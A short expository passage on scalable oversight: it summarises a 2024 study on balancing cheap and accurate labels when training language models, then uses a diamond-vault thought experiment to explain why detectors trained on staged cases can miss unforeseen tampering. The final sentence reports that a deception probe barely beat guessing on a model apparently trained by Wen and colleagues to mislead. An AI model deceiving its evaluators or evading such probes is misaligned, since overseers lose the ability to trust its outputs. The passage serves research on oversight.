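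In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose studied how to divide a labelling budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, accurate ones. They trained language models on yes-or-no classification tasks with one kind of label or both. Depending on the budget and the task, the best choice was mostly cheap labels, mostly expensive ones or a mixture. In some cases, the mixture gave higher accuracy for less money than either kind alone. However, they did not train a policy to seek out the errors in the cheap labels.

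Even a few trustworthy labels may be hard to get for the vault. The owners could stage robberies and label the footage correctly, since they would know where the diamond was, but a detector trained on that footage might still miss a method nobody thought to stage. Similarly, the probe that worked on planted deception did barely better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues trained.
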